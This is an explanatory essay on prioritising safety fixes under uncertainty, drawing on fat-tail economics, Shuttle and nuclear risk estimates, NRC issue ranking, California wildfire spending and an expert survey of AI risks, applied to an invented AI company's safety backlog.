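In Weitzman's argument, outcomes follow a thin-tailed bell curve, but nobody knows how wide it is. A few observations can't rule out a very wide curve, so a careful forecaster has to average over many possible widths. The resulting forecast has a heavy tail even though the underlying process does not. Weitzman then assumed that the harm from each further loss grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. As losses get larger, the harm grows faster than the forecast probability shrinks, so the expected harm is infinite.

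For example, a sum like this grows without limit under a power law with $\alpha = 1$ if there is no largest possible loss. If the smallest loss is $1 million, losses between $1 million and $10 million contribute $2.3 million to the expected loss. Losses between $10 million and $100 million are ten times rarer but ten times larger, so they also contribute $2.3 million, as does each further tenfold range.

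William Nordhaus (2011) replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that the result holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the harm from losing the last of one's consumption is unlimited. With any upper limit on that harm, the expected harm is finite. Unlimited harm would also imply that society should pay almost anything to remove even a tiny chance of ruin, and people do not behave that way or think they should.

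Weitzman accepted that a limit would remove the infinity but argued that the answer would then depend heavily on the limit. The limit matters more when the tail is heavier. In the example with $\alpha = 1$, raising the largest possible loss from $1 trillion to $100 trillion increases the expected loss only from about $15 million to $19 million. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the same change increases it tenfold, from $2 billion to $20 billion.

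Nordhaus's reply is enough to allow the calculation for the invented company, because D has a stated loss of $5 billion, but someone chose that figure. If D could cost $50 billion in one case out of ten, its expected loss would nearly double, and no record of past attacks would show whether to include that possibility.

### The Space Shuttle

Spaceflight is a rare case where estimates of a small probability can be compared with what happened. In January 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch on the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official investigation, that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA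 could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of a loss within 25 flights would have been 1 in 4,000. With the engineers' figure, it would have been about 22%. Evidence already supported the higher figure, since 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed. Feynman thought careful selection and inspection might reduce the failure rate to slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials disregarded the earlier failures because most of those rockets had carried no crew.

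Even the engineers were too optimistic, according to NASA's later analysis. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk at earlier points in the programme. Published summaries differ slightly. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) repeats a newspaper's report that the risk was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 on the next 16 and 1 in 90 by 2011. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives 1 in 12 for the first flight.

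The retrospective figures are also estimates, and they might be too high. If the risk had been 1 in 10 per flight, NASA would have had only an 8% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss. Either NASA was lucky before Challenger, or the engineers' model, built after two disasters, somewhat overstates the early risk. But the managers' estimate was wrong by a factor of thousands on any of these figures.

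NASA learned little from its early successes. Hot gas had eroded rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. The erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal failed in a test, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning. Hamlin found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with the main causes of that risk.

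These errors would also have affected a ranking. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the true risk just before Challenger was about five times what a detailed risk model would have shown at the time. Most of the difference came from the hazards that destroyed Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. An engineer ranking repairs with such a model would therefore have placed the two most important ones too low.

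A change could also unintentionally make things worse. When NASA followed a federal directive to stop using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, more pieces of foam struck the shuttle, the kind of impact that caused the loss of Columbia. The total risk rose by about 80%, according to Benjamin and colleagues.

According to *Space Shuttle*, a report by the US Congress's auditors (GAO), the National Research Council reviewed NASA's methods after the Challenger accident. The council found that NASA relied too much on qualitative assessments and recommended more use of quantitative ones.

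Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a margin for risks that engineers don't know about or don't take seriously enough. They estimate that these risks are about four times as large as the known ones when a hierarchical organisation develops new technology under significant time pressure and doesn't put safety ahead of cost and schedule. Suppose the AI company had traced every route to D it could think of and arrived at 1 in 5,000. The margin would raise that to 1 in 1,000, which is enough to justify funding D. Adding the same margin to every item would leave the order unchanged, so the team has to judge which items have the most unknown causes. Most of the data behind the margin come from rockets, and nobody has tested it on AI.

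### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1975, US regulators published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full-scale attempt to calculate the probability of a serious accident at a nuclear power station. It used fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. A press release claimed that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

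Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) then reviewed the study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. They praised the method but found that the study had "greatly understated" its margins of error, which they blamed on scarce data, questionable statistics and poor treatment of single causes that disable several safeguards at once. Other errors overstated the risk, such as giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident. The reviewers could not tell whether the final probabilities were too high or too low.

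In January 1979, the NRC said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall accident risk reliable (NRC, 1979). It still let staff use the method to compare accident sequences if the sequences were similar enough and the data adequate.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Reactor Safety Study had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important contributors to risk, and both played a part in the accident. Lewis and colleagues had complained the year before that the NRC's research and regulation did not give these dangers enough priority. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits the accident with restoring the study's reputation.

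The study was therefore useful for ranking even though its overall probability estimate was in doubt. But its calculation left out inadequate control-room instruments, which Benjamin and colleagues note were a major cause of the accident. Lewis and colleagues also doubted its conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk, so parts of the ranking were uncertain too.

Experts also disagreed about the study's overall risk estimate. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study had most likely overestimated the risk by a factor of 12. Experience since then suggests the opposite. Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents with core melting in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 5,000, and conclude that the study's estimate was four to ten times too low. But three accidents are a small sample, and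 even if the study had been right, there would have been about a 4% chance of three or more. One of the three, Chernobyl, also involved a Soviet reactor design that the study did not cover.

An AI company can only partly apply the NRC's distinction between absolute and relative estimates. Several routes to D might involve the same attackers, model and safeguards, so the team could reasonably rank those routes even if the overall probability remained unknown. Comparing D with A is much harder, because the errors in the two estimates have different causes and will not cancel out.

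### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Even a careful calculation can contain a mistake, and for very small probabilities this possibility can matter more than the result. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the probability on the assumption that its argument is sound. The full probability is:

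$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Here $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ is that the argument is sound. In their example, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, so the second term is one in a million. The overall probability is therefore about a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

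A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of their papers if they all received as much scrutiny as leading journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, although the calculations are simple and lives depend on them. A risk analysis can also fail because its background theory is wrong or its model leaves out something important, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal either problem.

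Suppose an analysis puts D at 1 in 100,000. The team thinks there is a 10% chance that the analysis is badly wrong, in which case D's probability would be 1 in 100:

$$0.00001 \times 0.9 + 0.01 \times 0.1 \approx 0.001$$

The team should then use 1 in 1,000, which is above the break-even point. The same doubt hardly changes the estimate for A. If that estimate of 0.5 has a 10% chance of being wrong, the corrected probability is still between 0.45 and 0.55.

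Extra uncertainty can generally lower a probability as well as raise it, but Ord and colleagues point out that an estimate close to zero has almost no room to fall. They also respond to the objection that no analysis could ever be reassuring because every argument might be flawed. If a second, independent argument supports the same conclusion, both are less likely to be wrong than one alone. In the example, a second analysis that reached the same conclusion could reduce the chance of error from 10% to 1%, and D's probability to about 1 in 9,000, which is below the break-even point. A second team that used the same threat model and test results would provide much less reassurance.

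This method's weakness is that the new inputs are also guesses. If D's probability when the analysis was wrong were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, the result without a second analysis would be about 1 in 9,000. A team could also apply the same allowance for error to every far-fetched catastrophe on its list. The catastrophes would then all have similar probabilities, and their ranking would depend almost entirely on how bad each one sounded.

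### What 272 experts think about AI

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports the largest recent attempt to compare AI risks by their rare, extreme outcomes. It used a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

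The study covered 24 kinds of risk. Experts estimated severity only for the risks they knew about, which left between 34 and 163 people per risk. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a comparable intangible harm such as global democratic collapse.

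They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies keep up their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual were:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
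|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | Between 5% and 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five still had more than 10%, and all 24 had at least 5%. These probabilities can't simply be added, because one catastrophe could fall under several headings and the risks are probably correlated.

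The top five risks are nearly tied on average severity, and their intervals overlap. The intervals show the uncertainty in the panel's average, not how much its members disagreed. Saeri and colleagues report that disagreement about severity was greatest in the tails. Most experts placed the expected harm near the middle of the scale, but they differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe. Disagreement was greater for risks with no historical record, including misalignment and dangerous capabilities.

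The averages may also be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk, and some had volunteered, so they may worry more than most people. In earlier research, specialists gave higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records did. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but they defined catastrophe much more strictly (as 800 million deaths in one case), which explains part of the gap. Saeri and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. That is close agreement for such a difficult subject, but a tenfold difference is more than enough to change D's place in the backlog.

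*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from MIT, where several of the researchers work, concludes that risks this large require substantial mitigation. This supports spending more on AI safety overall, but it does not show which fix should come first, and the study's figures suggest that the order could change. Mitigations reduced the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by about 10 percentage points, as much as for dangerous capabilities, although competitive dynamics had a lower initial risk. Environmental harm was not among the five most severe risks under business as usual, but with mitigations it tied with weapons and cyberattacks at 12%.

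Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations only briefly, so experts may have imagined different measures, and nobody estimated what those measures would cost. They state that their ranking reflects perceived danger and is not a cost-benefit analysis of addressing each risk. They suggest a further Delphi study on how effective and practical particular mitigations are. To use the present results for D, a company would also have to estimate how much of the worldwide risk from AI-assisted weapons comes through the gap in its own screening, and how much of that share eight engineer-weeks would remove.

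## Does formal ranking repay its cost and change what gets fixed?

A better estimate of item D, the screening gap, would take staff time that the team could spend on repairs. The value of information is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by learning something before choosing:

$$\text{value of information} = \text{expected result of learning, then choosing} - \text{expected result of choosing now}$$

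If every possible answer leads to the same choice, the value is zero.

Suppose the team has eight engineer-weeks left and must choose between C (over-broad credentials) and D. Fixing C removes $1.2 million of expected loss a year. The team thinks D's yearly probability is equally likely to be 0.02% or 0.18%, which averages out at the 0.1% in the backlog. Fixing D would therefore remove either $0.5 million or $4.5 million, an average of $2.5 million, and the team would choose D. If it could learn the true probability first, it would switch to C in the low case:

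$$0.5 \times 1.2 + 0.5 \times 4.5 = 2.85 \text{ million dollars}$$

The answer is worth $0.35 million, counting one year of benefits. At $250,000 per engineer-week, the team should spend at most 1.4 engineer-weeks finding it.

Real studies can be wrong, and their value falls quickly as they become less accurate. If a study is right 80% of the time, a "low" result still leaves a 20% chance that D's probability is high. Fixing D would then remove $1.3 million of loss on average, still more than fixing C. The team would therefore choose D whatever the result, so the study would be worth nothing. A study that is right 90% of the time would be worth $150,000. Each week's delay in fixing D also costs about $48,000 in expected loss.

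A rough ranking of the whole backlog is better value. If its inputs were right, the calculated choice removed about $0.9 million a year more than the experts' choice. That would pay for 3.6 engineer-weeks of analysis, and filling in a five-row table might take a day. *Guideline 2.5-- Treatment of Uncertainty*, written for organisations that set priorities by risk, similarly advises matching the effort spent on uncertainty to the value of the information.

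### The nuclear backlog after Three Mile Island

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, ran one of the longest trials of this kind of ranking. Its backlog was made up of generic safety issues, which are concerns that might affect several or all nuclear plants. According to the NRC's *A Prioritization of Generic Safety Issues* (1989), staff first sorted these issues by engineering judgement in 1977. In early 1979 they began scoring each issue on factors such as safety significance and deadline pressure.

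The accident at Three Mile Island that March added many more issues. One critic of the NRC's draft Action Plan complained that it seemed to treat every task as equally important, although the work would severely strain the industry. The final plan of 1980 included priority points, but staff concluded that points were too subjective. They developed a calculation instead, and the Commission approved it in 1983:

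$$S = \frac{N \times F \times T \times D}{C}$$

$N$ is the number of reactors affected, $F$ is how much a fix would reduce the yearly frequency of an accident at each reactor, and $T$ is the average number of years the reactors have left. $D$ is the radiation dose to the public if the accident happens, in man-rem (the sum of everyone's doses). $C$ is the total cost to the NRC and the industry, in millions of dollars. The score is the dose avoided per million dollars.

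The score did not set the priority alone. Staff also compared the risk reduction with a level that always earned a HIGH rating, such as 1,000 man-rem over a reactor's remaining life. The two together gave a provisional rating:

| Risk reduction, as a share of the always-HIGH level | Score of 3,000 or more | 100 to 3,000 | 10 to 100 | Under 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100% | HIGH | HIGH | HIGH | HIGH |
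| 10% to 100% | HIGH | MEDIUM | MEDIUM | MEDIUM |
| 1% to 10% | MEDIUM | MEDIUM | LOW | LOW |
| 0.1% to 1% | LOW | LOW | LOW | DROP |
| Under 0.1% | DROP | DROP | DROP | DROP |

A HIGH rating meant that staff should try to resolve the issue as early as practical. They could plan work on a MEDIUM issue over several years if it didn't interfere with HIGH ones. By 1989, a LOW or DROP rating ended work on an issue once the responsible director approved the rating.

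Suppose a fix would cut the frequency of a severe accident by one in two million a year at 50 reactors with 30 years left. The NRC's dose figure for one class of severe release was 2.7 million man-rem, so the fix would avoid 2,025 man-rem. If it cost $10 million, it would score about 200 man-rem avoided per $1 million and rate MEDIUM, but at $25 million it would score 81 and rate LOW, and work on it would stop. Since 100 man-rem is one sievert, and the British nuclear example estimated 0.05 deaths per sievert, a score of 100 corresponds to about $20 million per death prevented.

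The inputs were often rough. For one NRC item on operating procedures, a contractor assumed that the changes would reduce operators' errors by 7% and bring a further 4.5% improvement elsewhere. The contractor applied these percentages to accident models of two plants, Oconee and Grand Gulf 1, which represented the two main types of US reactor. NRC staff described their process as neither rigorous nor precise, and treated the scores as an aid to judgement. They could raise a rating if, for example, the uncertainty was unusually large or a fix would become much more expensive once a plant was built.

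They also limited how much analysis they did. They didn't rank issues that were nearly resolved, because finishing the full evaluation was a better use of the time. They seldom calculated uncertainty ranges, usually because they had too little information, but imprecision mattered less when they needed only four broad categories.

Even so, the NRC could justify far more analysis than most AI safety teams. It valued a year of professional time at $100,000 and a day of reactor shutdown at $300,000. A fix that kept 50 reactors shut for one extra day would cost $15 million, the same as 150 person-years of analysis. A team deciding whether to do item B, which takes one engineer-week, would lose much less by choosing wrongly.

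### What the nuclear ranking changed

The calculation reversed some of the earlier priorities. The 1980 plan gave plant drills 190 points and work on reliability engineering 100, but the NRC's *A Prioritization of Generic Safety Issues* (1984) ranked drills LOW and reliability engineering HIGH. The new ranking may have changed how much attention each issue got, but the NRC's final list shows that staff closed both without a new rule or guidance.

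Staff gave a LOW rating to seven of the 11 quality assurance proposals and later dropped them, including one to compare the NRC's requirements with those of other agencies. Staff also gave a LOW rating to further research on how to test relief valves, although one that stuck open had played a central part in the accident. That rating is easier to justify because the NRC had already ordered tests of the valves themselves.

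The NRC had settled many of the most urgent matters before it had a formula. It ordered a first group of changes soon after the accident, such as having a technical adviser on each shift, and left them out of the ranking. It also left out any later issue serious enough to need immediate action. The formula therefore had the most influence on issues of medium importance, where judgement was least likely to give a clear answer.

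By 1993, the NRC could check its ratings against ten years of results. *A Prioritization of Generic Safety Issues* (1993) reports that about half of the resolved HIGH issues led to regulatory action, compared with only three of the 27 resolved MEDIUM issues. The ratings therefore helped predict which issues would lead to action. However, the same agency made both decisions using similar reasoning about risk and cost, which weakens the evidence that its ratings were sound. The results also don't show whether the ratings predicted accidents.

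Staff concluded that they had spent resources on many issues without improving safety, so they raised the risk thresholds. They acknowledged that plant operators had sometimes made voluntary improvements while an issue was under study, though the improvements from MEDIUM issues were usually marginal. They also gave cost less weight, because experience had shown that the size of the risk mattered most. The choice between C and D shows that an investigation can be useful even when it leads to no action. But if 24 of 27 investigations end that way, there should probably be a stronger reason for starting another in the same category.

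A HIGH rating also did not guarantee prompt action. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by a government watchdog group, accused the NRC of a cavalier attitude to its high-priority issues. It quoted an NRC spokesperson as saying in 1984 that the agency had created the generic category as an accommodation to the industry. POGO took this to mean that plants could then get licences while significant safety questions remained open. POGO was campaigning against the NRC's approach, but it identified a real weakness of backlogs, which is that managers can treat an issue as dealt with once it is on the list.

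NRC staff processed about 836 issues between 1983 and 1999, according to the agency's *Appendix G*. The NRC then stopped using the four ratings, which had ranked issues by risk and cost. Under the new procedure, which was closer to a threshold, it treated every issue that passed an initial screening as highly significant.

### California's wildfire spending

California's electric utilities have to justify their safety spending in public, so outsiders can challenge the calculations. In 2018, a power line belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. That December, the California Public Utilities Commission adopted a common method for the large utilities. Each would estimate the likelihood and consequences of a risk, convert the consequences into points, and divide the points a project removed by its cost to get the project's "risk-spend efficiency".

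The points combined safety, reliability and money, and each utility chose its own weights, within limits. PG&E's 2020 scale gave safety half the weight, with 100 deaths at the top of the range, and gave financial loss a quarter, with $5 billion at the top. Treating both ranges as straight lines, one death was worth 0.5 points and $1 million was worth 0.005, so:

$$\frac{0.5}{0.005} = 100 \text{ million dollars per death}$$

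US transport regulators were using about $12 million, and PG&E chose a higher figure. There may be good reasons to do so, but few people reading a table of points would have noticed the choice.

In December 2022, the commission replaced points with dollars. Utilities now divide a project's estimated benefits by its costs to get what the commission calls a cost-benefit ratio. Using dollars makes the value placed on a life visible. It also shows whether a project is worth its cost, since a ratio above 1 means that the estimated benefits exceed the cost. Risk-spend efficiency, the earlier measure based on points, could only show that one project was better than another.

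Extreme fires are the hardest to estimate. Utilities simulate how a fire would spread from many points along their lines in dangerous weather, and count the buildings and people in its path. Many of these simulations have covered only the first eight hours, although some of the worst fires burn for days. Analysts can instead fit a heavy-tailed distribution to past fires, but the expected loss then depends on the largest fire they assume is possible. Utilities may also give extra weight to the largest losses, much as some companies look at worst-case averages. Each of these choices can make an expensive project look better or worse.

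The main dispute has been about burying power lines. Suppose burying a line costs $3 million a mile and prevents 98% of the fires it would start, while covering it with insulation costs $0.8 million a mile and prevents 65%. These round numbers are roughly in line with those in the debate. With $8 million and ten equally dangerous miles, a utility could cover all ten and prevent 65% of the fires, or bury 2.7 miles and prevent about 26%. Covering is the better use of a limited budget, but it leaves about a third of the risk in place. If the utility buries the lines later, it will have paid for both.

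PG&E asked to bury about 2,000 miles of line between 2023 and 2026. The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, argued for covering far more line. One draft decision would have allowed PG&E to bury only 200 miles, and another 973. In November 2023, the commission approved burying 1,230 miles and covering 778. The analysis appears to have changed what PG&E could build, but it didn't determine the mileage, since decision-makers with the same evidence arrived at figures that differed sixfold. They were also weighing the effect on customers' bills.

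A ranking can also have little effect on which work gets done. In April 2021, the commission placed PG&E under closer supervision because of how it had cleared trees around its power lines the year before. PG&E had ranked the lines by risk, yet less than 5% of the enhanced clearing it completed was on the 20 most dangerous. A company that only checked how many miles its crews had cleared could have missed this. An AI company could check for the same problem by comparing the fixes its engineers finished each quarter with those at the top of its list.

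In 2022, California's State Auditor found that the state office that reviews utilities' wildfire plans had approved some despite serious deficiencies.

### Estimates made to fit a decision

People who already know which project they want can choose assumptions that support it. In July 2021, PG&E announced that it would bury 10,000 miles of power lines, and it later revised its pending spending request to include more of this work. Once a company has made a public promise, its analysts have little reason to look for evidence against it, though the order of events here does not prove that anyone distorted the estimates.

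Thresholds make this easier because people can see how large an estimate needs to be. In the invented backlog, someone who wants D funded only has to argue for a yearly probability above 0.00074. Under the NRC's 1989 rules, a small increase in the estimated dose could turn a LOW issue into a MEDIUM one and keep it from being dropped. A reviewer can look for this by plotting past estimates. If many are just above a threshold and few just below it, people have probably been adjusting them.

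When the evidence was doubtful or conflicting, NRC staff generally gave an issue the highest reasonable rating. This reduced the risk of overlooking a serious problem, but it also created an incentive to leave the uncertainty unresolved.

California's best protection against a flawed risk model is probably the groups that oppose utilities in their cases. Groups that contribute substantially to a case can recover their costs, so they can afford experts to challenge the utility's model. An AI company's safety backlog is usually private, but the company could still give someone with no stake in the result access to the calculations and ask them to argue against the top-ranked fix.

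### Small fixes, large fixes and old items

If managers judge a team by how many issues it closes, the team will choose B and E before D, whatever the ranking. Ranking by an accurate ratio can also keep postponing D. Suppose enough small problems that are quick to fix arrive each quarter to fill the team's ten weeks, and each has a better ratio than D. The team would never fix D, even though its choice each quarter was sensible.

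The NRC's table limited how much cost could raise or lower a risk's priority. A large enough risk was rated HIGH even if no affordable solution was known, so that someone would look for one. A trivial risk was rated DROP even if the fix was cheap, because fixing it would divert attention from more important work. An AI company could copy both rules, though the second needs some care because many trivial issues may have a common cause that is worth fixing.

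Old ratings also become wrong as evidence changes. In 1984, the NRC listed the performance of emergency cooling sumps as an unresolved safety issue. After a pipe break, pumps draw water from these sumps to cool the reactor, and loose insulation could clog the sump screens. The NRC closed the issue in 1985 without requiring existing plants to change. In 1992, insulation clogged the equivalent screens at Barsebäck, a Swedish plant, much faster than engineers had expected. The NRC opened a new issue on sump clogging in 1996, and US operators eventually installed much larger screens.

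The NRC periodically reviewed its LOW issues for new information. Adding the next review date to a backlog takes almost no effort. Adding a trigger as well, such as a new model release or an incident at another company, is more useful because important evidence may appear between scheduled reviews.

Some safety recommendations stay open for decades. The US National Transportation Safety Board first called for automatic train control in 1970, after a fatal collision in Connecticut. Congress required a modern version in 2008, and railways finished installing it in December 2020. The board counts more than 150 accidents in those 50 years that the technology could have prevented. Those accidents killed about 300 people.

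A formal ranking might also have delayed this work, even though the delay looks like a clear failure to set priorities. When regulators wrote the rules to carry out the 2008 law, they estimated that the system would cost about 20 times as much as its safety benefits were worth. A recommendation's age is therefore a good reason to review it, but doesn't show that it should have come first. An overdue item needs a decision, either to fund it by a certain date or to reject it and record why.

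### Fixes that cause failures

A fix can also do harm, and teams under pressure have less time to check for this. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed an update meant to help detect new attacks. The update was faulty and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

AI could make this problem more common by finding flaws faster than people can safely repair them. Some open-source maintainers have already asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. But attackers can use AI to find the same flaws, so defenders have good reason to hurry.

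A ranking should subtract this risk from the benefit of a fix:

$$\text{net benefit} = \text{expected loss removed} - (\text{chance the fix fails} \times \text{loss if it does})$$

The NRC asked its staff to consider whether a change might introduce new dangers or complexity, though its formula had no term for this. In the invented backlog, removing permissions from the company's agents (item C) could stop some of them from doing work that customers rely on. If there were a 10% chance of a $3 million outage, C's net benefit would fall from $1.2 million to $0.9 million, or $0.18 million per engineer-week, which would put C behind A.

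Testing can prevent part of the loss. If one extra day of testing halved the chance of an outage, it would save $150,000 on average. It would cost $50,000 in staff time and an expected $3,300 or so from leaving C exposed for another day. For a flaw that attackers are already using, a day's delay could cost far more than the outage, so the team should probably release the fix in stages, starting with a few systems where the team can quickly undo a mistake.
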